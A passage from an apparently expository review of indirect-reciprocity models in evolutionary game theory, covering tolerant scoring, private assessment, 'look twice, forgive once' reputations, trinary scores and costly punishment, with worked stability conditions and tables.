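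A lower c therefore does not always make cooperation more secure. It makes every stable norm more secure in the baseline stability test, but here it can make refusing a bad recipient not worthwhile, because the refusal saves little and adds a defection to the refuser's own record. ALLC then spreads. This was the first step towards collapse in the donation game with image scoring, but tolerant scoring limits the spread. Berger and Grüne prove that when c/b is below 0.19, there is exactly one mixture of tolerant players and ALLC that no other threshold strategy can invade. As ALLC becomes more common, fewer people check records, so a few defections do less harm and refusing bad recipients becomes worthwhile again. At c/b = 0.1, the mixture is about 53% tolerant players and 47% ALLC.

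There is no such result above 0.36. Strict players can invade there, but they can't sustain cooperation by themselves. Berger and Grüne leave open what happens after they invade.

The range also depends on the error rate. Solving the same equations for any ε below one half gives

ε(2 − ε) < c/b < 4ε(1 − ε),

so helping must cost roughly between two and four times ε as a fraction of the benefit. If only 1% of intended help fails, the range is 0.02 to 0.04. Fewer mistakes make this rule less stable, which is the opposite of what happens with the norms in the baseline test. Forgiving one defection in two gives everybody an allowance of refusals. If honest mistakes use up very little of it, people can save money by using the rest on purpose. With b = 3 and c = 1, tolerant players need an error rate between about 9% and 18% to be stable by themselves.

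### Larger samples

A larger sample fixes much of this, because it lets people tolerate a smaller share of defections. The next table applies Berger and Grüne's formulas to samples of five.

| Defections forgiven out of 5 | Can sustain cooperation up to an error rate of | Stable for c/b at ε = 1% | Stable for c/b at ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.20–0.65 | – |
| 2 | 17% | about 0.003 | 0.24–0.44 |
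| 3 | 40% | below 0.0001 | 0.016–0.018 |
| 4 | 80% | below 0.0001 | about 0.0005 |

At an error rate of 1%, forgiving one defection in five is stable when the cost of cooperating is between a fifth and two thirds of the benefit. Forgiving one in two would work by itself only when the cost is 2% to 4% of the benefit. How many defections to forgive depends on how often people fail to cooperate through no fault of their own.

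The ranges for different values of k never overlap. At a given error rate, more tolerant rules are stable at lower costs. In the gaps between the ranges, a mixture of two neighbouring rules is stable. At ε = 10% and c/b = 0.1, for example, some people forgive two defections and the others forgive three.

Cooperation with k = 4 can survive error rates of up to 80%, but at that level people help less than 20% of the time. Berger and Grüne suggest interpreting such a high error rate as poverty, where people want to help but often lack the means. In a poor society, observers would have to be very forgiving to sustain even a little help.

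Berger and Grüne measured the share of all combinations of ε and c/b between 0 and 1 that have a cooperative ESS. The share for a single rule eventually falls as the sample grows, while the share including mixtures seems to rise steadily. They infer that for very large samples a stable cooperative state would exist whenever helping costs less than half the benefit.

For samples of two, the formula above gives a share of exactly one eighth for the tolerant rule alone and one third with mixtures. These shares weight error rates between 40% and 50% as heavily as those below 10%, where most real cases presumably lie. For error rates below 10%, samples of two allow stable cooperation in about 19% of combinations.

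### Other simple rules

Threshold strategies leave out some simple alternatives, such as helping people with either zero or two defections in the sample. Berger and Grüne also allow every deterministic rule for helping or refusing based on the number of defections in the sample, which gives 2ⁿ⁺¹ strategies. The tolerant rule is still stable for some range of c/b, except in rare cases where another rule produces exactly the same helping rate as the residents.

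With n = 2, k = 1 and ε = 0.1, players who help after zero or two defections, but not one, have a helping rate of 0.72, which is slightly closer to the residents' rate than strict players' rate is. They can invade when c/b is above 0.35, so the upper limit of the range falls from 0.36 to 0.35.

### Can a population learn to be tolerant?

In a talk with the same title as the 2011 article, Berger (2010) studied how behaviour changes over time when people choose between ALLC, ALLD and tolerant scoring with two observations. In the model, a few people at a time switch to whichever strategy currently has the highest payoff. Berger assumed values of b, c and ε at which tolerant scoring is stable, and concluded that in the long run everybody becomes a tolerant discriminator and mostly cooperates.

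The payoffs in the talk imply that this depends on the starting point. Let z be the share of tolerant players and p the rate at which they currently help. They earn more than defectors only if

z · (1 − ε) · (2 − p) > c/b.

With b = 3, c = 1 and ε = 0.1, the share of tolerant players, z, has to exceed about 19% if nearly everyone else defects, and about a third if everyone else is ALLC. As in image scoring, refusing a defector counts as a defection in a player's own record. Rare tolerant players mostly meet defectors, and refusing them adds more defections to their records than the rule tolerates, so they refuse each other too. Berger and Grüne say that a few discriminators can't rescue a population in which everybody defects.

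Still, if tolerant players are common at the start, they displace both ALLC and ALLD, which discriminators who see only one past action can't do.

### Small costs of looking

Berger and Grüne argue that Suzuki and Kimura's result, that even tiny reputation costs rule out cooperation, doesn't apply to tolerant scoring. Where a tolerant rule is stable, every alternative considered earns strictly less, so the tolerant rule still earns the most after subtracting a small enough cost of checking records.

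In the example with b = 3, c = 1 and ε = 0.1, tolerant players earn only 0.0048 more than ALLC players before the cost of checking. ALLC players don't check, so a checking cost above about half a percent of c lets them invade.

This doesn't immediately destroy cooperation, since the population can again settle at a mixture. But even in a population of ALLC players, only about 1% of samples contain two defections, so someone who checks records saves c in about 1% of meetings. If checking costs more than 0.9% of c, nobody gains from it, everyone becomes an ALLC player and defectors can invade. So Berger and Grüne are right that an arbitrarily small cost does no harm, but in this case the cost has to be very small. Asking two neighbours about a villager probably costs more than 1% as much as doing a small favour, though perhaps not a large one.

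### The coin-flipper objection

The most serious objection is that cooperation based only on past actions can't survive when people can use any strategy, including helping at random. Heller and Mohlin (2015), in *Stable Observable Behavior*, proved this for the donation game. Heller and Mohlin (2017), in *Observations on Cooperation*, reached the same conclusion in a model where a few people stick to fixed behaviour whether or not it benefits them.

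With two observations, b = 3, c = 1 and ε = 0.1, a newcomer among tolerant players does best by helping about 81.5% of the time. None of the threshold strategies produces this rate, because strict players help 71% of the time, tolerant players 89% and ALLC players 90%. A player who ignores records and helps in 81.5% of meetings earns 1.793, more than the residents' 1.778. The tolerant rule was stable at c = 1 only because none of the rivals considered had a helping rate between 71% and 89%.

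At exactly c/b = 0.2, the residents' own helping rate of 8/9 earns the most. A newcomer who helps at that rate regardless of records earns the same as the residents and can spread by chance. Either way, as such newcomers spread, a smaller share of people check records, so people with bad records lose less help, and ALLD can eventually invade.

Berger and Grüne concede that nothing within their model can prevent this. They consider only deterministic rules, on the grounds that people have limited memory and cognition. This isn't a very convincing reason to exclude coin-flippers, who need neither memory nor information. However, the coin-flippers' advantage in this example is less than 1% of the residents' payoff. People who learn by comparing noisy payoffs might take a long time to notice it, and new tolerant players may arrive for other reasons in the meantime. Tolerant scoring is probably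 best described as stable against obvious alternatives, which is also the kind of stability researchers have mostly tested for image scoring.

The same objection doesn't apply to simple standing or stern judging, where coin-flippers refuse good recipients and lose their good name for it.

### Games where it pays to match the other player

Discriminators in the donation game have no direct incentive to treat recipients differently, because helping reduces their payoff by c whatever the recipient does. In other social dilemmas, a player gains more by defecting against a defector than against a cooperator, which economists call strategic complementarity. For example, driving off a predator is much more dangerous alone than with a partner.

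The table compares a donation game in which both players decide at the same time with a risky joint task.

| | Donation game (b = 3, c = 1) | Risky joint task |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 2 |
| Defecting on a cooperator | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperating with a defector | −1 | −5 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| Gain from defecting on a cooperator | 1 | 1 |
| Gain from defecting on a defector | 1 | 5 |

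In the standard notation, with payoffs rescaled so that mutual cooperation gives 1 and mutual defection gives 0, a player gains g by defecting against a cooperator and l by defecting against a defector. Strategic complementarity means g < l. The joint task has g = 0.5 and l = 2.5, while g = l in every donation game.

Under strategic complementarity, Heller and Mohlin's 2017 model has a stable cooperative outcome if people see at least two of a partner's past actions, even if random strategies are allowed. Everybody cooperates with a partner whose sample shows no defections and defects on one with two or more. After exactly one defection, some people cooperate and others defect. With samples of two, the first group are tolerant players and the second are strict. In Heller and Mohlin's example, with g = 1 and l = 3, five sixths are tolerant and one sixth are strict. A defection in the record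 suggests that the partner may defect again, and defecting gains more against a partner who defects, so people have a selfish reason to use the information.

The share of strict players has to stay below 1/n. Each defection appears in n later samples on average, so if more than 1/n of the people who see it defect in response, each defection causes more than one new defection and cooperation breaks down.

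### Simple records

*Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) gives a stronger result with a different kind of tolerance. Each person's record counts all their defections so far, and errors sometimes add one. A record is good if it contains fewer than K defections. Two people cooperate if both have good records, and otherwise both defect. Clark and colleagues call these tolerant trigger strategies. Unlike in tolerant scoring, people also consider their own record, and a bad record is permanent. The share of good records doesn't fall to zero because people with bad records eventually die and newcomers with clean ones replace them.

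These strategies can be strict equilibria even if people can use any strategy, meaning that anyone who chose differently in any situation would earn less. This answers the coin-flipper objection, because someone who cooperates at random sometimes cooperates with a partner who is sure to defect, and loses l.

If K is too low, errors soon give most people bad records, and if it is too high, people with clean records can defect for a while without consequences. When lives are long and errors rare, two conditions limit h, the share of people with good records.

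A newcomer with a clean record must not want to defect on a good partner. Clark and colleagues show that this requires g < h.

The other condition concerns a player who is one defection away from a bad record and meets a partner whose record is already bad. By cooperating, the player would keep a good record but lose l. A good record earns 1 in each later meeting with another good player and lasts until the next meeting with a bad one, so it is worth h/(1 − h). The player follows the strategy and defects only if l is larger than this, which means h < l/(1 + l).

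Both conditions can hold only if

g < l/(1 + l),

and the share of good records can then come as close to l/(1 + l) as one likes. In the joint task, l/(1 + l) is about 0.71, which is above g = 0.5. Up to 71% of people can therefore have good records, and both partners cooperate in about 51% of meetings. The condition is stricter than g < l. With g = 0.5, l has to be above 1, so slight complementarity isn't enough for these strategies, although others may still sustain some cooperation. If g is equal to or greater than l, records of a person's own actions can't support any cooperation as a strict equilibrium.

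The share of people who end up with good records can also depend on the starting point. With an average life of five rounds, errors in 2% of cases and K = 2, there are three steady states, in which 99%, 92% and 65% of people have good records. A population that starts with only good records ends up at 99%, and one that starts with only bad records ends up at 65%. With K = 1, every starting point leads to the same state, in which only 25% have good records.

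Clark and colleagues treat the donation game as a borderline case that has received too much attention. Many joint activities do involve complementarity, but the result doesn't extend to the one-way favours that indirect reciprocity was meant to explain. A stranger who gives directions or lends money bears the same cost whether or not the recipient would have done the same. For such favours, tolerant scoring remains stable only against a limited set of rival strategies.

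### What observers have to see

Tolerant scoring requires information about several of each recipient's individual past actions, so it can't be used where observers see only what a team achieved, as in the example of the coauthored report. But donors don't need to know anything about the people whom the recipient helped or refused, and nobody has to maintain or pass on an up-to-date label. A donor with n = 2 can ask two people what happened to them, and each only has to remember one event.

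Donors don't need to agree with each other. Each draws a separate sample, so one may help a person whom another refuses. As under image scoring, this doesn't cause disputes about whether the refusal was justified.

The owner has to choose the neighbours at random, though. If the villager chooses them, even someone who has helped only two people will look perfect. Random sampling from the whole past also stops a person from quickly restoring a bad record by helping just before asking for a favour. Since donors give people without a record the benefit of the doubt, defectors would gain from moving away and starting again under a new name.

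Berger and Grüne assume that observers always recognise refusals. If a refusal has a 10% chance of passing for help (a detectability ξ of 0.9), the same equations give a stable range of about 0.15 to 0.27 for n = 2, k = 1 and ε = 0.1, instead of 0.19 to 0.36. Cooperation stays at 89%, but with b = 3 and c = 1 strict players can now invade. Missed refusals make the rule more lenient than intended, so refusing more often becomes worthwhile at a lower cost.

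Cooperation doesn't require complementarity if observers have slightly more information. Heller and Mohlin also let observers see what both players did in each sampled meeting. In the donation game, cooperation is then an equilibrium if the benefit is more than twice the cost. Cooperation is also an equilibrium in every social dilemma of this kind if observers see how a person treated cooperators but learn nothing about how the person treated defectors. Refusing a defector then never harms anyone's record, much as simple standing protects justified refusals, but recipients don't need reputations. In *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020) similarly find that records that depend on both players' actions can support any action that leaves people better off than they could guarantee for themselves, while records of only a person's own actions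 support fewer.

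## Pooling several observations when observers disagree

Second-order norms, unlike tolerant scoring, need observers to agree about recipients. Under private assessment, a donor may refuse to help someone for what seems a good reason, but an observer who thinks well of the recipient may see the refusal as selfish. In the gossip groups described earlier, such disagreements arose only between groups, but here they can arise between any two people.

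### How one mistake divides three people

In *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023) illustrate the problem with three people, here called Cora, Dan and Eve. All three use stern judging and start out thinking well of each other.

1. Dan helps Cora. Eve misjudges the act and now thinks Dan is bad.
2. Eve meets Dan and refuses to help him. Cora and Dan both think Dan is good, so they now think Eve is bad.
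3. Cora meets Eve and refuses to help her. Dan approves, but Eve thinks well of herself, so she now thinks Cora is bad.

The original example ends at step 2, and step 3 follows from the same rule. Cora and Dan now like each other and dislike Eve, who dislikes them both. Without another mistake, no further meeting can change these opinions. If Dan helps Cora again, for example, Eve sees him helping someone she considers bad and condemns him again.

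If Dan had helped Cora a second time before step 2, Eve would have corrected her opinion of him, because she still thought Cora was good. So the mistake spreads only if somebody acts on it before it is corrected. Under simple standing, helping anyone counts as good, so Dan's second act of help would correct Eve's opinion even after step 3.

### Why opinions end up at a coin toss

In a large population, new mistakes keep occurring, and stern judging leaves people confused about who is good. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2022) worked out why in *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*. In their model, everyone watches every act and judges it separately. A person's "goodness" is the share of the population that thinks well of them.

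Suppose a recipient has a goodness of 80%, meaning that 80% of observers consider them good. If the donor helps, those 80% approve and the other 20% disapprove. If the donor refuses, the 20% approve and the 80% disapprove. Assessment errors then multiply the distance between the donor's goodness and 50% by q = 1 − 2μ. With μ = 0.02, the donor ends up with a goodness of 78.8% after helping or 21.2% after refusing.

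The donor may next be a recipient, and that recipient's donor then inherits an even more evenly split opinion. Stern judging never restores agreement, so the share of observers who consider each player good drifts towards one half. At this error rate, a unanimous opinion becomes a 75–25 split after 17 such steps.

Defectors also end up with a good reputation among half of the observers, because half of the observers approve of any given refusal. Stern judges therefore help an ALLD player as often as they help each other, and ALLD invades however large the benefit is. Simple standing avoids this, as it does between gossip groups, because each act of help removes earlier disagreement about the helper.

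### Which norms survive

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023) tested all 16 second-order assessment rules against each other. Everyone in their model helps exactly the people they personally consider good, so competing strategies differ only in how they judge others. A rule that judges everyone bad takes the place of ALLD, and one that judges everyone good takes the place of ALLC.

Only three rules were ever evolutionarily stable. Judging everyone bad was stable at any b and c. Shunning was stable only in a narrow range, and people who use it help each other at a rate of only about μ. Simple standing was also stable, with a cooperation rate of about 1 − 2μ when errors are rare.

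Simple standing is stable only if b/c lies between a lower and an upper limit, and this range widens as errors become rarer. With μ = 0.1, simple standing was stable at b/c = 3, but image scoring could invade at b/c = 1.1, and the rule that judges everyone good could invade at b/c = 20.

Earlier simulations by Hilbe and colleagues found that simple standing fails under private assessment. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki attribute the difference to method, because the simulations measured how likely a new strategy was to take over a finite population by selection and chance rather than testing for evolutionary stability.

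### How much agreement cooperation needs

Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, trace many of the conflicting results to one quantity, how closely people's opinions of a third person agree. Let h be the probability that an observer thinks well of a random person, and h_G the probability that a second observer does too, given that the first does. Then h_G equals h if opinions are independent and 1 under public assessment.

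Opinions are independent if a single, randomly chosen observer sees each act and tells nobody. Murase and Hilbe prove that no second-order norm can then make cooperation evolutionarily stable. A donor who refuses people with a bad reputation looks to everyone else like a donor who refuses people at random. The help a donor receives therefore depends only on how often they help, and rises linearly with it, as in tolerant scoring with one observation.

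In a population that uses simple standing with μ = 0.02, 87.5% of opinions are good, and each extra percentage point of helping brings 0.84 points more help in return. Helping everyone is best if 0.84b is greater than c, and helping nobody is best if it is smaller, so refusing help only to those seen as bad is never the best choice.

The proof covers populations with a single norm. *Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators* (Okada, Sasaki and Nakai, 2017) reports simulations of private assessment in which discriminators and ALLC players can coexist stably. It is unknown whether such mixtures would withstand a wider range of rivals.

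When opinions are correlated, discriminators can be stable. For simple standing, the conditions reduce to

1/(q · h_G) < b/c < 1/(q · h_B),

where h_B is the chance that an observer thinks well of a person whom the donor thinks is bad. Under simple standing, helping improves a donor's name only with observers who think the recipient is good. The left side ensures that enough observers share the donor's good opinions to make helping worthwhile. The right side ensures that few enough observers disagree with the donor's bad opinions, so that refusing is safe.

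If everyone watches every act and errors are rare, the range is roughly 1 < b/c < 2. The upper limit arises because h_B is about one half. When a donor thinks someone is bad, the donor is about equally likely to be alone in thinking so, because of a mistake, or to agree with nearly everyone. About half of all refusals therefore damage the donor's reputation.

### Reconciling the two results

The two papers' results on private assessment are compatible. One finds stable cooperation, while the other proves it impossible when opinions are independent, which they aren't when everyone watches the same acts. Under simple standing with μ = 0.02, watching the same acts is enough to raise h_G to about 0.98, but under stern judging h_G stays at 0.5.

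The two papers also allow different rivals, which affects the upper limit on b/c. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki vary how rivals judge, while Murase and Hilbe, in their analysis of correlated opinions, vary how rivals act. With μ = 0.1, the formula above gives a b/c range of about 1.44 to 2.18, yet simple standing was stable at b/c = 3 in the other model.

The likely reason is that nobody in that model always helps. Even the rule that judges everyone good is subject to errors, so a player who uses it mistakes one person in ten for bad and refuses to help them. With b = 3 and c = 1, people who use simple standing earn 1.63 per round and this rival earns 1.60, but an ALLC player would earn 1.70. Simple standing is therefore safe from people with other opinions over a wide range of b/c, but players who always help can invade unless the benefit is less than about twice the cost. Neither analysis lets rivals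 differ in both judgement and behaviour, and Murase and Hilbe note that a rival whose judgements agree better with everyone else's might invade.

### Ways to bring opinions together

Gossip raises h_G directly. In *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation* (Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2023), people copy each other's opinions between rounds of observation. With b = 3, c = 1 and μ = 0.02, the model's equations imply that stern judging becomes stable once gossip lowers 1 − h_G to about 18% below its value for independent opinions. Only 60% of opinions are good at that point, but the share rises with more gossip.

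How people reach agreement matters, though. *Making public reputation out of private assessments* (Mun, Le and Baek, 2024) describes a model in which opinions are numbers between 0 and 1, and people average them. Averaging makes everyone agree, but under stern judging they agree that everyone is half good. Only four of the leading eight norms, including simple standing, kept full cooperation stable against errors. Under all four, a good person can help a bad one without losing their good reputation.

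### Look twice, forgive once

*The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes* (Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues, 2024) studies a remedy that needs neither gossip nor institutions. Each observer looks at n of a donor's actions, chosen at random, and judges each one by the social norm. The donor gets a good reputation if at most k of these verdicts are bad. If each verdict is good with probability v, the chance of a good reputation is the same sum as for tolerant scoring, with v in place of the helping rate p. The two rules are identical if the norm is image scoring. "Look twice, forgive once" is the case n = 2 and k = 1, where the chance of a good reputation is 1 − (1 − v)².

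To see how this creates agreement, take stern judging with independent opinions and error rates μ and ε both equal to 2%. Suppose each observer considers 90% of people good. A donor then helps 0.98 × 0.9 = 88.2% of recipients. An observer should approve when the donor helps someone the observer considers good or refuses someone the observer considers bad, which happens in 0.882 × 0.9 + 0.118 × 0.1 = 80.6% of cases. Assessment errors lower the share of good verdicts to 79.3%.

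Observers who look once now think well of only 79.3% of people, while those who look twice and forgive one bad observation think well of 1 − 0.207² = 95.7%. Repeating the calculation gives the following table, in which "agreement" is the chance that two observers have the same opinion of a person.

| Update | Look once: good opinions | Look once: agreement | Look twice, forgive once: good opinions | Look twice, forgive once: agreement |
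|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 82% | 90% | 82% |
| 1 | 79% | 67% | 96% | 92% |
| 2 | 66% | 55% | 99% | 97% |
| 3 | 54% | 50% | 99.6% | 99% |

The forgiving observers settle at 99.8% good opinions. They would reach that level even from a start of 50%, so the rule can also restore agreement after it has broken down completely. The observers watch different actions and never talk to each other, but they agree because nearly everyone ends up with a good reputation.

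Observers using this rule still detect defectors. They consider an ALLD player good only about 4% of the time, compared with half the time for stern judges who look once.

### Results across norms

Michel-Mata and colleagues let discriminators compete with ALLC and ALLD under four norms, with b/c = 5 and both error rates at 2%. Discriminators who looked once were not stable by themselves under any norm. Those who looked twice and forgave nothing did even worse, because a second look gave them another chance to see an isolated bad act. Those who looked twice and forgave one bad act were stable under all four norms.

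They then added the strict discriminators as a fourth competitor:

| Norm | Cooperative outcome | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Mostly forgiving players, a few strict ones | 99.5% |
| Simple standing | Mostly forgiving players, a few strict ones | 99.4% |
| Stern judging | Only forgiving players | 99.8% |
| Shunning | Only forgiving players | 99.8% |

These rates count intended help, so with a 2% chance of failing to help, actual cooperation is about two percentage points lower. The population also has to start with enough discriminators, since a few forgiving players can't invade a population of defectors.

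The result for shunning is striking, because only half of all donors help under that norm even when reputations are public. But it depends on the assumption that people begin by thinking well of everyone. Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay (*Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity*, 2024) proved that under each standard norm, reputations based on single observations settle in the same state whatever people think at first. With several observations, the end state can depend on initial opinions. Michel-Mata and colleagues report two possible end states only for n of 3 or more, but their equations also give two for shunning with n = 2. In that case, if less than about 63% of opinions are good at the start, the share of good opinions falls to around 4%.

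Cooperation also survived when some people used image scoring and others used stern judging, even if nobody switched norms. Under both norms, helping a good person earns a good reputation and refusing to help one earns a bad reputation. Once most people have good reputations, the norms rarely lead to different judgements, and forgiving one bad judgement is enough in most of those cases.

### How much would people look and forgive?

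If n is fixed and k can evolve, people forgive more when errors are more common or helping requires less sacrifice. Berger and Grüne found the same pattern for tolerant scoring. Discriminators also win from a wider range of starting points when n is above 2.

When Michel-Mata and colleagues fixed the tolerated share of bad verdicts and let the number of observations, n, evolve between 2 and 10, the population usually settled on the smallest n available, even though observing doesn't reduce anyone's payoff in their model. Better-informed observers recognise each other as good more reliably, which helps them cooperate. But they also give more good reputations to less-informed players, who can then sometimes refuse help and keep those reputations. The second effect usually dominates, although larger samples can evolve when errors are frequent or the benefit is high.

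When both n and k could vary, players who looked twice and forgave once typically coexisted with stricter players who looked four, six or eight times. The stricter players alone couldn't resist ALLC and ALLD, but the mixture could.

### Random helpers again

Although opinions here are independent, the proof by Murase and Hilbe does not rule this out. As with tolerant scoring, a second observation makes a player's payoff nonlinear in how often it helps, so discriminating can beat both always helping and never helping. However, observers still cannot distinguish a resident from a player who helps at random at the residents' average rate.

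Michel-Mata and colleagues tested such random helpers under image scoring. With b/c = 5, those who helped at a rate between 0.8 and 1 could invade a population that looked twice and forgave once. A mixture of forgiving and strict players resisted random helpers at every rate the researchers tried, and they present this as an important advantage of mixtures.

This conclusion probably doesn't hold, because the test used only helping rates in steps of 0.1. In the mixture, strict players help about 90% of the time and forgiving players about 98%, and no tested rate falls well inside that gap. With b = 5 and c = 1, the model's equations imply that both resident types earn about 3.902 per round, while a player who helps at random 94% of the time earns about 3.908. This advantage is less than 0.2%, so it might take a long time to matter, but the coin-flipper objection to tolerant scoring applies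 here too.

### Other kinds of leniency

Generous scoring is image scoring in which observers give a person who refuses to help a good reputation with probability g. If opinions are independent, this works only when g = 1 − c/(q·b), which is about 0.65 for b = 3, c = 1 and μ = 0.02. Every strategy then earns the same, so other strategies have no advantage but can still spread by chance.

Random forgiveness does little for more complex norms. Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021) added it to the leading eight in *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*. In one simulation, 90 players were split equally between one of these norms, ALLC and ALLD, and observers misperceived 5% of actions. Followers of the norm thought badly of each other 11.6% of the time and well of defectors 7.5% of the time. When they forgave 5% of bad verdicts at random, these figures rose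 to 12.5% and 13.9%, because people forgave different acts and so disagreed more. When they instead helped 5% of the people they would normally refuse, without changing their opinion of them, the figures were slightly lower than with no generosity, at 10.9% and 7.4%. Observing two actions and forgiving one bad one avoids the problem because forgiveness then depends on what else the person has done.

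Scores with more than two levels also make single mistakes less damaging. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023), each observer adds a point to a person's score for a good verdict and subtracts one for a bad verdict. On a scale from −5 to 5, people with a score of 0 or more count as good, so a person at the top stops counting as good only after six bad verdicts in a row. Four of the leading eight norms reached cooperation rates well above 75% even when observers misperceived 10% of actions. Populations also recovered from a single disagreement more often and faster than with two-valued reputations.

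A third reputation can even make image scoring stable. Tanabe, Suzuki and Masuda (2013), in *Indirect Reciprocity with Trinary Reputations*, used good, neutral and bad, with public assessment and error rates of 2%. Helping moves a person up one level and refusing moves them down one. Someone who helps good and neutral people and refuses bad ones drops only to neutral after a justified refusal, and usually recovers at the next meeting. Which population is stable depends on b/c:

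| b/c | Stable population under image scoring |
|---|---|
| 1.94–8.23 | Mixture with players who refuse only neutral people |
| 8.23–12.53 | Only players who help good and neutral people |
| Above 12.53 | Mixture with ALLC |

Cooperation exceeds 94% in all three ranges. It can be undermined by a player who looks only at their own reputation, refusing to help when it is good and helping otherwise. Without errors, this player always receives help but gives it only half the time, earning b − c/2 instead of b − c. Tanabe and colleagues found that the cooperative populations resist such players if one refusal can sometimes take a person straight from good to bad. Some severity towards people with the best reputations is therefore needed to stop them from exploiting their standing.

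### Do people excuse justified refusals?

Experimental evidence on how people judge others is mixed. Tanabe and colleagues cite Milinski and colleagues' 2001 experiment, among others, as evidence that people judge by image scoring. In *Cooperation among strangers with limited information about reputation*, Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2005) found that people cooperated more when they knew what their partner had last done, and more still when they also had information about the partner's earlier partners. This suggests that people use second-order information when they have it.

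*Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* (2020) reports that people neither credit nor blame a donor for refusing a bad recipient. Of the standard norms, staying comes closest to this, because it leaves the donor's reputation unchanged in that case.

Tateishi and Imada found that people rate justified refusals more favourably than unjustified ones, which shows that people excuse justified refusals to some extent. Testing whether people also approve of them would require a comparison with donors whose behaviour is unknown.

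## Paying to punish people of bad reputation

In the models so far, people with a bad reputation are at worst refused help. This threat is weak when help is worth little more than it costs, or when people can often refuse unnoticed. Costly punishment adds a harsher option to the donation game, letting the donor pay α to make the recipient lose β.

Punishment makes a bad reputation more harmful, but it also leaves both the punisher and the person punished poorer. In *Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment*, Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2009) found that the losses nearly always outweigh the gains. Murase later found that whether they do depends on which mistakes observers make.

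### Three actions

Ohtsuki and colleagues let the donor help, refuse or punish. An action rule specifies one of these actions towards good recipients and one towards bad recipients, so there are nine action rules. An assessment rule judges the donor good or bad for each of the six combinations of action and recipient reputation, so there are 2⁶ = 64 assessment rules. Ohtsuki and colleagues checked all 576 pairs of rules under public assessment, with assessment errors as the only mistakes. Murase's model is the same except for detectability ξ, the chance that observers see a defection as a defection rather than as help.

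Six of the nine action rules are easy to rule out. Defectors invade a population that helps everyone, and punishing everyone is never stable. Refusing to help good people and punishing bad ones earns less than refusing to help anyone. The other three rules treat bad people better than good ones, so they are ordinary rules with the labels swapped.

That leaves ALLD, which is stable under every assessment rule, and two cooperative norms. Under a CD norm, donors cooperate with good recipients and defect on bad ones, as the discriminators in earlier sections do. Under a CP norm, donors also cooperate with good recipients but punish bad ones.

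### A good name is worth more

In the baseline stability test, a good reputation was worth b because it determines whether one later donor helps its holder. Under a CP norm, that donor gives b to a good person and makes a bad one lose β, so a good reputation is worth b + β.

As in the baseline test, assessment errors shrink the effect of helping a good recipient on the donor's name by the factor q. A refusal harms the donor's name only if observers notice it, which adds the factor ξ. Under a CD norm, helping therefore pays if

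q · ξ · b > c,

and under a CP norm it pays if

q · ξ · (b + β) > c.

Donors also have to be willing to punish. A donor who meets a bad recipient can refuse for nothing, while punishing costs α. Punishing pays only if the donor's own name depends on it. If observers approve of punishing a bad person and condemn the alternatives, the condition is

q · (b + β) > α.

Suppose b = 2, c = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 3, and nobody makes mistakes. A good reputation is then worth 5, which easily justifies spending 1 to help a good person or 0.5 to punish a bad one.

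### What observers have to condemn

Under any stable CP norm, observers approve of helping a good person and condemn refusing to help one. If punishing costs less than helping, they must also condemn punishing a good person. Otherwise donors could keep a good reputation at a lower cost by punishing everybody.

For dealings with bad people, Murase's conditions allow three assessment rules:

| Helping a bad person | Refusing a bad person | Punishing a bad person | Condition, besides q·ξ·(b + β) > c |
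|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Bad | Good | q(b + β) > α |
| Good | Bad | Good | α < c and q·ξ·(b + β) > α |
| Bad | Good | Good | q(1 − ξ)(b + β) > α |

The rule that accepts only punishment is stable in the widest range of conditions. As in stern judging, donors get a bad name whenever they depart from the action rule. Detectability does not appear in the stability condition because observers also condemn helping a bad person, so a donor who refuses to punish gains nothing if observers mistake the refusal for help.

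Under the rule that accepts both refusing and punishing, donors can keep a good reputation by refusing, which is free. They pay to punish only if observers mistake refusals for help so often that refusing puts that reputation at risk. With perfect detection, the rule is never stable.

According to Ohtsuki and colleagues, under the successful norms people who follow the action rule keep a good reputation, and anyone who chooses a less costly action than the rule prescribes must get a bad one. More costly actions need no penalty, since people already have a reason to avoid them.

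Observers need slightly less information under CP norms than under simple standing or stern judging. Under the two rules that condemn refusing to help a bad person, refusing is bad whoever the recipient is. An observer who sees a refusal therefore doesn't need to know the recipient's reputation, which matters only when the donor helps or punishes.

If observers also approve of helping bad people, they judge helping and refusing as image scorers do, and need the recipient's reputation only to judge punishment. Image scoring failed because discriminators lost their good reputation when they refused to help bad people. Here donors can punish a bad person and keep their good reputation, as long as punishing lowers their payoff less than helping would.

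### The cost to the population

Under the best norm of either type, a share 1 − μ of people have good names at any time. In a CD population, people earn b − c when recipients are good and nothing when they are bad. Counting one turn as donor and one as recipient, the average payoff is

(1 − μ)(b − c).

In a CP population, each meeting with a bad recipient also costs the donor α and the recipient β, so the average payoff is

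(1 − μ)(b − c) − μ(α + β).

Whenever both types of norm are stable, the CD population's payoff is higher by μ(α + β). Punishment can therefore improve matters only where refusing help is not enough to sustain cooperation. With perfect detection, this requires q < c/b, so reputations must be quite unreliable. But when reputations are unreliable, many people have undeserved bad reputations, and everyone in a CP population keeps punishing them, which lowers the payoffs of both the punisher and the punished.

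Ohtsuki and colleagues illustrate the problem with b = 2, c = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 2:

- Above q = 1/2, refusing bad people is enough, and the CD norm pays most.
- Between 3/7 and 1/2, only the CP norm sustains cooperation, and it pays more than universal defection.
- Between 1/4 and 3/7, the CP norm is still stable, but everyone would earn more if nobody ever helped or punished.
- Below 1/4, only universal defection is stable.

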